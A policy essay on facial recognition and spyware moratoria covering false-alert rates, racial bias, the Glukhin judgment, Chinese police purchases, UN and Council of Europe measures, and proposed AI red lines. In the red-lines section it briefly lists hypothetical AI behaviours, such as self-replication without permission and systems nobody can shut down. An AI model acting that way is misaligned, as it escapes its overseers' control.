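The police figure is useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being stopped by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Nine of the 292 alerts were incorrect, or about 3%, which is more than 4,000 times the official rate. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist, so the software scans more than a million faces that could trigger a false alert and only a few hundred that could trigger a correct one.

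A 3% error rate among alerts is still low, but it would not take much to raise it. At worst, the system that the National Physical Laboratory tested for British police would give a false alert for 1 in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000. Suppose the Australian system had performed at that rate:

1. Scanning 1,380,882 faces would have produced about 230 false alerts.
2. The trial's other 283 alerts would have stayed the same. Assume that all of them were correct.
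3. The total would have been 513 alerts, of which 230, or 45%, would have been wrong.

The software would still have been right about more than 99.9% of the people who walked past.

The share of wrong alerts also rises when few wanted people pass the camera. On London's railways, the rate of false matches per face was less than a third of Western Australia's, but the trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests. A regulator should therefore ask for false alerts both per face scanned and as a share of all alerts. The UN human rights office's condition that a system have no "significant accuracy problems" does not specify either measure.

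### Who bears the mistakes

Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

That claim depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were Black and the false alerts fell on passers-by at random, eight or more out of ten would involve Black people about one time in 18, which is just within the range statisticians usually attribute to chance. If only a quarter were Black, it would happen about one time in 2,400. Without knowing that proportion, an outsider can't tell whether the software treats Black people worse, and ten cases are too few to measure any difference precisely.

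NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than white ones. Some newer products do better, and IDEMIA says NIST placed it in the top tier for fairness in false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates false matches from failures to recognise someone, which depend heavily on image quality. Better lighting and cameras may therefore help police find the people they want without removing racial differences in false matches.

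The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is falsely matched. Software confuses people more easily when they are of the same race, sex and age, so a list with many young Black men gives other young Black men more chances of a false match. The Metropolitan Police attributes imbalances in its alerts to where it deploys, mainly in crime hotspots. But South West Londoner reported that facial recognition arrests are not distributed across London in the same way as offences. If so, some areas get more of this policing than their crime would explain, and improving the algorithm would not change that.

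So far the most serious documented mistakes have come from the United States, mainly from searches of stored images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests there by March 2026. That figure includes only cases that came to light. In one of them, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

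Police in London say no false alert from live recognition has ever led to an arrest. This difference from stored-image matching is plausible, because a person stopped after a live alert can show an officer identification on the spot. A match from a stored image may lead to an arrest days later, when the detective already believes the match is correct. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest could prevent many such mistakes. In Woodruff's case, checking the footage again would have been enough.

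Private users of facial recognition have less reason to check its results. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and a false match led to a search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted higher rates of false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

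Safeguards can largely remove the part of the harm that comes from errors if someone enforces them before the mistakes happen, but Rite Aid's customers got that protection only afterwards.

### A protester the cameras identified correctly

The software appears to have made no mistake in the case of Nikolay Glukhin. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), he travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within two days, and arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest.

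Russian law let him demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless he used a "quickly (de)assembled object". The Moscow courts ruled that the cardboard figure counted as one because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283).

Nobody could prove directly that police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use, and the government did not answer the European Court's question about it. Glukhin said officers told him that the cameras in the underground had identified him. The Court accepted that police had used the technology, since nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly from an anonymous picture.

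The Court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, with the "highest level of justification" for live use. Russian law did not limit when, why or on whom the technology could be used. The Court also objected to the use itself, because Glukhin had harmed nobody and his offence was minor, so a judge's permit would not have made the search acceptable.

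Both supporters and opponents of a ban can cite the *Glukhin* judgment. The court called the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester incompatible with the values of a democratic society, but it also accepted that fighting crime depends heavily on modern identification methods, and it expressly left open whether police facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as a demand for safeguards rather than a finding that the technology is inconsistent with fundamental rights, and this is the better reading. British judges have also accepted regulated use, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

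Limiting recognition to serious offences would have protected Glukhin in principle, because failing to give notice of a cardboard figure is far less serious than the crimes that the EU's exceptions require. But Moscow's use of cameras shows that such a limit offers little protection if the government does not want it. The government decree providing for recognition cameras in the underground concerned transport security. Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live recognition by 2017 and about 175,000 by September 2020. Russia stopped taking part in the case in March 2022 and left the European Convention on Human Rights that September, so the ruling did more to set a standard for other European states than to restrain Russia.

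One case can show how the system works but not how often police use it this way. The judgment quotes a report on other Russian protesters, some of whom faced proceedings more than six months after a demonstration. According to the report, police did not use the technology on a large scale against other minor offences, such as jaywalking, which suggests that the main aim was to persecute political opponents.

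### Chinese police purchases and later unrest

China provides the best statistical evidence that facial recognition can weaken protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy the technology in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. From nearly three million government contracts, they also identified 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

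When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make the cameras appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead predicted unrest using the weather, which police can't control. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether unrest also broke out locally. The economists then checked whether the same weather had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition.

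Police facial recognition weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a one standard deviation increase in weather favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of police facial recognition reduced that effect by about 0.23, a quarter of its size in the average prefecture. Where police had bought more high-resolution cameras along with the software, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

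The economists tested whether well-run or wealthy cities might buy more technology of every kind and also have less unrest. Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services had no detectable effect on unrest, which counts against that explanation. They also could not explain the result by past unrest, police hiring or local politicians' hopes of promotion.

The study still has weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the purchases were under human control, so another form of repression that grew alongside them could explain part of the effect. The main estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, although it gets slightly stronger when the economists control for more local conditions. Censorship might also hide unrest, though Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for more and less politically sensitive events. They do not believe that China's political stability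 depends mainly on AI.

Supporters of regulated use can fairly object that China has no independent courts to enforce limits, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a camera van in Croydon. But it does show how the equipment may help a government that wants fewer protests, which is what supporters of a ban worry about.

The study also bears on whether a moratorium should cover sales. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, companies had produced about ten (49%) more software products than they otherwise would have. Many were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Even a country whose police use such a product carefully may be buying technology developed partly with money spent on political repression.

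### Whether cameras keep people away from protests

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear the consequences. The Chinese study's findings are consistent with a chilling effect but can't isolate one, because a count of unrest can't separate people who stayed home from people police had already arrested. In Glukhin's case, the European Court wrote only that facial recognition "could have" a chilling effect on protest.

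Most direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from surveys like those the UN human rights office cited in 2022, which mainly covered communications surveillance. Surveys could overestimate the effect, since some people who report a fear of surveillance would still go to a march that mattered to them. They could also underestimate it if the most frightened people refuse to answer. Researchers would learn more by comparing turnout at similar demonstrations with and without announced facial recognition.

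Privacy International's October 2026 report collects cases of authoritarian uses of technology. According to EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, police have used facial recognition to identify, monitor and track protesters, both openly and in secret. Some governments have banned face coverings at protests to make this easier, which removes one of the few protections that protesters control.

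The report has case studies from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom, with more pages on the UK than on the others combined. Privacy International also applies the word "authoritarian" to democracies when their use of technology systematically undermines democratic principles or normalizes the surveillance of communities. These cases make it hard to argue that only Russia and China use facial recognition at protests. But Privacy International was looking for abuse, so its examples can't show what share of deployments are abusive, or whether stricter laws make abuse rarer.

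A study might find no chilling effect even while police were secretly identifying everyone at a protest, because cameras can't deter people who don't know about them. Once the practice becomes known, people may suspect every camera.

### Arrests and crime

The benefits are easiest to see in arrests. The Metropolitan Police reports more than 2,100 from live facial recognition. By October 2025 the total had passed 1,400, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. In Croydon, officers found a man wanted for a rape the previous November. They also arrested a 36-year-old woman who had been wanted for over 20 years in connection with an assault in 2004, when she was in her mid-teens. Police might never have found her otherwise, but her case is a much weaker justification for scanning a high street than his.

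Arrest counts can't show how many of those arrested police would have caught anyway, or how soon. They also leave out most of what the cameras do. Big Brother Watch (2025) noted that most people flagged by London's cameras were not wanted for arrest. In Western Australia, police made 122 arrests, but half of all alerts led officers to registered sex offenders.

Costs vary greatly. South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million on facial recognition from 2017 and made 93 arrests, or about £38,000 per arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. By 2024 its annual spending had fallen to about £188,000 and false alerts had dropped steeply, so the early figures are probably too high to reflect current costs. Results also depend on location. Croydon's cameras scanned slightly fewer faces than the rail police's trial but led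 to 173 arrests, while the rail trial led to none.

The main claim that live recognition reduces crime also comes from Croydon. During the six-month pilot, crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21%. If the cameras caused these declines, that is a large benefit, far more valuable than the arrests alone.

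The cameras may not have caused the fall in crime. The Metropolitan Police did not report a comparison with a similar area that had no cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. It chose Croydon because crime there was high, and places with unusually high crime often improve the next year without any intervention. Neighbourhood officers were also present throughout each operation and may have deterred offenders. The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras were on for about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. Taking 173 suspects off the streets could still reduce crime when the cameras are off, particularly as 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, but the figures are not enough to establish that it did.

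In January the police also credited facial recognition for London's record-low murder rate, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. This is much weaker evidence than the Croydon figure, because so many other things affect a city's murder rate.

### Findings that should change minds

A controlled trial would be the hardest test for supporters of regulated use. A police force could pick 40 similar high streets, run cameras in a randomly chosen half, and send the same number of officers to each street. If the streets with cameras had no more arrests for serious offences and no less crime, there would be little benefit to weigh against scanning the public. Supporters should also reconsider if auditors found that police routinely searched for people they were not legally allowed to search for, or if fewer people attended protests after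 a democracy introduced cameras under strict rules.

People who want a moratorium accept that evidence could end it. Low false-alert rates, measured independently on the street and broken down by ethnicity, should persuade them that one condition for lifting it has been met. They would also need several years of audits showing that regulators notice violations and stop them. If well-funded regulators kept failing to do so, supporters would have reason to think a moratorium too weak and prefer a ban.

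Error rates should hardly affect the case for a permanent ban, which rests on what a government can do with software that works. It would matter more if strict limits held under a government with a strong motive to break them, for example because courts refused its requests and police obeyed the rulings. Observing this would take years, and success in one country would not guarantee it in another. Good evidence that cameras find endangered people whom other methods miss could justify a narrow exception sooner, and ARTICLE 19 and others have already accepted one for Britain.

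Western Australia Police plan an internal evaluation of their trial, covering performance, effectiveness, community impact and compliance. They would have to publish the ethnic makeup of both the crowds and the people flagged to help settle the argument about bias. Showing that the arrests depended on the cameras would also require results from similar places where officers worked without them.

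## Have the calls changed what states do?

No spyware-exporting country has announced a general halt to sales since David Kaye asked for one in 2019. Neither the Human Rights Council nor the General Assembly has adopted the moratoriums that Michelle Bachelet recommended in 2021. Governments have blacklisted a few vendors and signed voluntary codes, and Italy suspended some uses of facial recognition. Most of these measures had causes besides the UN calls.

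### One government's support and Israel's shorter list

Costa Rica was the first state to support a spyware moratorium. Access Now's *Stop Pegasus* reports that in April 2022 Catalina Devandas, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called for an "immediate moratorium" on using spyware, to last until there were rules in place to safeguard people's rights. By including use, she went further than the eight UN experts of 2021, who had asked only for a halt to sales and transfers. But she was speaking at an online event that Access Now hosted, and no vote followed. Amnesty International wrote that year that "states" had taken up Kaye's call, but it cited only Costa Rica.

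Israel, unlike Costa Rica, had several well-known spyware vendors to restrain. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. This is probably the closest an exporting state has come to stopping sales, though companies could still sell to the remaining 37 countries.

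Earlier that month the US Commerce Department had blacklisted NSO Group and another Israeli vendor, Candiru. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) describes a "presumption of denial", under which American companies seeking a licence to supply them should expect to be refused. Israel had more reason to worry about this than about the UN experts' statement in August.

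Spyware remains widespread. In October 2026 Apple warned targeted users in 99 countries, according to *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026). These warnings do not show whether abuse is rising or falling, because Apple may be getting better at detecting it.

### The American order of 2023

In March 2023 President Biden prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* points out that the order does not cover purchases by state and local police or spyware that the government makes itself. The paper also notes that an agency may still buy a product if the agency itself determines that the risks are not significant.

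The order survived the change of president, but the policy around it has weakened. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) describes a $2 million contract between Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the spyware company Paragon Solutions. The Biden administration paused the contract in 2024 to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and it was closed out in January 2026. In April, ICE's acting director told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers, and that the agency complied with the order. He did not name the tool, and outsiders do not know whether agents obtain a warrant first.

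In December 2025 the Treasury also lifted sanctions on three people linked to the spyware Predator. A Greek court convicted one of them two months later. NSO was still on the Commerce Department's blacklist in May 2026, but it was lobbying to be removed and had appointed a close ally of President Trump as chairman. In August the White House issued a memorandum intended to let private businesses spy on or sabotage certain foreign actors, as Larson (2026) reported in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*.

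### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and civil society together to address commercial hacking tools. It is now the main international effort on spyware, and its goal is responsible use rather than a halt.

The first product of the Pall Mall Process, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), is voluntary. Supporting states intend to consider the risk of internal repression when they license exports and to limit each export to a specific user and a lawful purpose. They also agree to provide independent oversight of their own agencies and to explore excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts. Kaye had asked for several of these safeguards, but he wanted them in place before sales resumed, whereas under the code sales continue while governments work on them. States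 also agreed that export controls should not impose "undue market restrictions" on other states, which a government could cite against a moratorium.

Twenty-seven countries have signed the code. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines, for companies, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Under these guidelines, companies should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. This amounts to a moratorium on dealing with individual high-risk customers, and it covers servicing, which the UN experts left out in 2021. But the company assesses the risk itself and faces no penalty if it continues. Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches, as Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international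 Pall Mall Process*.

*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Israel and India, which both have spyware vendors, had not joined the process by July. It also quotes Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who thinks the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to "an embrace of use". Defenders of the process answer that drafting its code started new debates inside governments. Both may be right, but nobody can yet measure the results because signatories have no common system for reporting what they have done.

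### What states voted for at the UN

Three weeks after Bachelet published her report, the Human Rights Council adopted *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) without a vote. States recognised that AI can endanger privacy, including through facial recognition, but did not call for a moratorium. Instead, they recognised "the need to further discuss and analyse" the right to privacy, oversight, and necessity and proportionality in surveillance. The Council repeated this passage when it returned to the subject in October 2023.

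The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on digital privacy roughly every two years since 2013, but those adopted since the calls of 2021 have not demanded a moratorium. ARTICLE 19, commenting on a UN resolution about human rights defenders, asked that all future resolutions on the subject recognise the need for a moratorium on surveillance technology. Sponsors usually want such resolutions to pass without a vote, which gives any government with a surveillance industry a chance to negotiate weaker wording.

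The UN General Assembly came closest to Bachelet's position in March 2024, in its first general resolution on AI. It called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. These provisions correspond to the ban and the high-risk moratorium Bachelet had recommended, but both are weaker. The resolution does not mention sales, define "undue", or cover military AI. It also contains no equivalent of her separate moratorium on remote biometric recognition. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation was stronger on surveillance, because in it states accepted that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, but neither document is binding.

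### The Council of Europe's duty to consider a moratorium

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, mentions moratoria in its 2024 treaty on AI. Under article 16(4), each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

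If a party's police run live facial recognition in railway stations and the government believes the practice is lawful, article 16(4) does not require it to do anything. If the government concludes that the practice violates human rights, it must consider a moratorium but may choose a milder measure, such as a new code of practice. A government would rarely admit to such a violation while the cameras were running. The article is most likely to help campaigners when a court or regulator has already found a violation, because they could then ask the government to show its assessment.

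Parties also need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The phrase "related to" makes this exemption broader than the one in the EU's AI Act, which covers only systems used exclusively for such purposes. Under the convention, a government could try to exclude a camera network that police also use against ordinary crime.

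The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and its early signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. It binds only signatories that ratify it, and it cannot enter into force until five have done so, including three Council of Europe members. No signatory ratified it in the first year.

In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places by public authorities and private companies until a specific law was in place, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. It later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. This was a real moratorium, with an exit condition and a deadline. But it exempted courts and prosecutors, and police could still use the technology if the data protection authority approved. It therefore restricted shops and town councils more than it restricted the police, who were Bachelet's main concern.

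### The American moratorium bill

On 25 September 2026 five Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would:

- stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics;
- prohibit spending federal money on such systems;
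- make certain grants to states and local governments depend on their adopting similar moratoriums;
- keep evidence gathered in violation of the act out of court;
- let affected people sue.

Only a later act of Congress could lift the prohibition, as with any ban, so the name "moratorium" is a little misleading. Earlier versions were closer to a true moratorium because they listed what the later act had to contain, including minimum accuracy rates by skin colour, gender and age. But the list could not have bound a future Congress, which could repeal it.

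The bill has almost no chance of passing soon. Lawmakers first introduced it in June 2020, but it failed to advance in that session, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. All the sponsors that IANS names are Democrats, while Republicans control both chambers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The moratorium bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. A friendlier Congress could revive it, but would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

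The sponsors particularly object to a mobile facial recognition app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection use. In February, some of them had introduced a narrower bill that covers only those two agencies and would also make them delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026). It targets the use that currently angers voters most, so parts of it may be easier to pass, for example as a condition on the agencies' funding.

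### How much the calls caused

Some proposals came too early to have been influenced by Bachelet's September 2021 report, which recommended a general moratorium on biometric recognition in public. *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology* (Vanian, 2020) reported the first version of the American bill 15 months earlier. Filippo Sensi, an Italian MP, proposed his country's moratorium in April 2021, and the European Commission published its draft AI Act, with limits on live recognition, the same month.

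On spyware, the UN experts and the American government were reacting to much the same discoveries about NSO's customers. American officials also learned that spyware had been used on their colleagues' phones, which gave them a separate security reason to act. The blacklisting and the 2023 order would probably have happened without any call for a moratorium.

Costa Rica's statement is the clearest result of the calls, since the ambassador made the same kind of demand at an event hosted by one of the groups campaigning for it. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution is probably another. Its wording is so close to Bachelet's that the drafters probably worked from her report or a text based on it. The calls may also have helped put the word "moratorium" into the Council of Europe's convention, but their influence there is harder to establish because European campaigners had been asking for bans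 and pauses for years.

The calls may have had a less visible effect by making voluntary codes look like a moderate compromise. The codes may also have weakened the calls, because a government that has signed one can say it has dealt with the problem. Neither idea can be tested, because no one can observe what states would have done without the calls.

### Driftnets and executions

The General Assembly can only recommend a moratorium, but states have sometimes complied. In the 1980s fishing fleets, mainly from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, set driftnets tens of kilometres long on the high seas. The nets caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with squid and tuna. In 1989 the Assembly recommended a moratorium from mid-1992, except in regions where the states concerned took effective conservation measures based on a joint, statistically sound analysis. The evidence over the next two years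 did not convince the Assembly that such measures could prevent the harm. In 1991 it called for a full global moratorium by the end of 1992, and the large fleets stopped. Some illegal fishing continued, and European boats kept using shorter nets for about another decade.

The driftnet moratorium's exception resembled Bachelet's conditions for lifting a moratorium, because both required those who wanted to continue a practice to show that it was safe. But the driftnet moratorium also set a date by which the fishing had to stop without that evidence. Bachelet set no date by which states had to meet her conditions or switch off their cameras.

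The Assembly has had less success with executions. In 2007 it called for a moratorium on them, with 104 states in favour and 54 against. It has repeated the call regularly since, and 130 states supported it in December 2024. Amnesty International found that the number of countries carrying out executions fell from 24 in 2007 to 15 in 2024, but countries had been giving up the death penalty for decades before the first vote. The countries that execute the most people have not stopped. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions in 2024, the most since 2015, and that figure excludes the thousands it believes take place in China.

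Three differences help to explain these results, and they can be applied to surveillance.

| | Could outsiders see violations? | Who lost by complying? | Who could punish violators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-seas driftnets | Usually, from ships, aircraft and catches landed in port | Several hundred boats from a few places, while rival fishing fleets gained | The United States, by refusing fish imports |
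| Executions | Often, but China keeps its figures secret | Governments that want to keep the penalty | European institutions, which make abolition a condition of membership, but few others |
| Spyware sales | Rarely, and usually after a forensic test of a victim's phone | Vendors and the governments that buy from them | Licensing offices in vendors' home countries, and the United States through blacklists and sanctions |
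| Facial recognition in public | Cameras are visible, but the software and stored-image searches are not | Police and security agencies | National courts and, for its members, the EU |

The comparison suggests that a halt to spyware sales is more achievable than a halt to facial recognition. But two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and driftnet crews could switch to other fishing methods more easily than some governments will give up a surveillance power.

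Spyware vendors depend on foreign customers, investors and technology, so a large economy can hurt them. NSO has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, and its main aim is thought to be getting off the blacklist. Other companies can also take vendors to court. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, won an order that bars NSO from hacking the service, though NSO is appealing. The United States is the country best able to punish vendors, but it is also a customer. It gave up little when it acted against driftnets, because the large fleets were foreign, but a president who acts against spyware may take a tool away from his own agencies.

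British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have access to such tools, which means many governments stand to lose something under a moratorium. Victims cannot easily force change through the courts. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in Europe they face years of litigation while governments cite national security to avoid giving answers.

A moratorium on facial recognition would be more like one on executions than one on fishing. When a government scans its own citizens, no other country loses fish or trade, so foreign governments have little reason to penalize it. They have sometimes done so anyway. In 2019 the United States blacklisted several Chinese facial recognition companies over the treatment of Uighurs, but those companies also competed with American ones. A General Assembly call for a moratorium on facial recognition would probably win its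 first votes from states that hardly use the technology, and might take decades to affect the heaviest users.

The visibility of violations is the easiest of the three conditions to change. Sweden already requires its police to report each use of live recognition. If governments also had to publish their contracts for matching software and spyware, outsiders could at least see who was ignoring a moratorium. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that participants in the Pall Mall Process discussed in November how to make implementation more concrete, but they have not yet agreed on a way to report it.

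## Mass surveillance in proposed international AI red lines

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It includes one sentence against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. No other text accepted by so many governments goes as far on this subject, so advocates of an international red line on surveillance usually start with it.

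Proposals for AI red lines tend to overstate UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that promotes the campaign, both describe the recommendation as a call to prohibit AI social scoring and mass surveillance. It actually says that AI systems "should not be used" for these purposes, at the end of a passage on proportionality. The recommendation is not binding. UNESCO can ask governments what they have done about it, but it can't inspect a camera network or penalise a state that builds one. The OECD article also says the Council of Europe's AI convention contains a moratorium, when the convention only obliges its parties to consider one.

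The 193 states also did not include the United States or Israel, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023.

Russia and China were members, and neither had to explain how its own systems fitted the sentence. Many of Moscow's cameras were already running live recognition, and Chinese local governments were running "social credit" schemes that foreign critics describe as social scoring. These governments most likely agreed because they gave up nothing by doing so. The recommendation does not define mass surveillance, so a government can accept the sentence and regard its own cameras as a way to search for wanted people. Britain, also a member, describes its police deployments in much that way.

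### What the Global Call asks for

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

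The organisers' own timetable was more modest. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in July would define a fuller set. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty. Even if every step had succeeded, the red lines would not have been enforceable until a treaty was in place.

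The campaign distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on what an AI system itself may do. It gives ten examples. The six use limits concern:

- control of nuclear weapons
- lethal autonomous weapons
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pose as humans
- harm to children
- persuasion of whole populations by AI that outperforms human experts

The four behaviour limits concern cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that nobody can shut down. The organisers say these are only examples, and that scientists and diplomats should decide the actual red lines.

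### Six domains without surveillance

After the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. Participants included representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, researchers from AI companies, and leaders of civil society groups. According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

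Mass surveillance is not among the six areas, although it was on the campaign's list of examples and a red line on it has the broadest formal support from governments of any on that list. The organisers do not explain its absence. They write that the six areas "surfaced independently", which somewhat overstates the case, since the same campaign convened all the workshops.

The absence of mass surveillance from the six areas doesn't mean that the participants approved of it. AI control of nuclear launch isn't named either, and hardly anyone at the workshops can have favoured that. Some participants may have thought the UNESCO recommendation had already dealt with surveillance, though autonomous weapons stayed on the list even though states have discussed them at the UN for years.

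The campaign's argument that red lines are feasible offers a better explanation. The campaign describes them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. An engineered virus crosses borders, whereas a camera network in one country's stations mostly affects people there. This can't be the whole explanation, because much of the harm AI does to children also stays within one country. Another part is that many governments want surveillance, while none wants to defend harm to children.

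Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for this explanation because armies want them too, but each army also has to fear its rivals' weapons. Mass surveillance is unusual in that many governments want it for themselves and few fear it from each other. Spyware can be an exception, which may be why the United States acted against spyware vendors after someone used their products on American officials.

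Surveillance may also have received less attention because of the technology involved. Companies already test their most capable models for help with weapons and hacking, so workshop participants had existing thresholds to discuss for those risks. Facial recognition does not need a frontier model, and police were using it long before these tests existed. That would explain why AI company researchers thought of other risks first. It is a poor reason for governments to leave surveillance out, because general-purpose AI can now read and sort the communications, travel records and footage that agencies collect, which used to require staff.

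It is unclear from the campaign's account which of these reasons mattered most. The most worrying possibility for rights groups is that governments' interests were the main reason, because better drafting wouldn't change those interests.

### Trying to define the line

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that drafters define a red line by first marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For mass surveillance, two definitions are worth trying.

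Under a broad definition, governments may not use AI to identify or analyse anyone they don't already have a specific reason to look for. A narrow definition only prohibits them from using AI to compile or search records of the general population's movements, contacts or communications.

| Practice | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that record by name everyone who passes | Prohibited | Prohibited |
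| AI that searches a whole country's phone records for possible suspects | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A police van that scans a crowd for wanted people and deletes everyone else's templates | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Software that scans all private messages for child abuse images and keeps only the matches | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Cameras that scan everyone but alert police only to government critics | Prohibited | Allowed |

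The broad definition matches what most people mean by monitoring the public and is close to the ban that Access Now and others sought in 2021. But it would prohibit even what Swedish law allows, because cameras used to find one named person also scan everyone else. The EU would have to repeal the exceptions in its AI Act. The definition could also conflict with another of the campaign's aims, since some governments and child protection groups want software to scan private messages for abuse images.

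More states would accept the narrow definition, but it misses one of the worst uses, identifying protesters. Finding Nikolay Glukhin, the man with the cardboard figure, with Moscow's cameras did not require a record of every passenger. Drafters could fix this by adding the UN human rights office's rule that police must never use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. This combination seems the most promising, but it would still depend on governments being honest about their purpose. For example, the official purpose of the Moscow underground's cameras was transport security.

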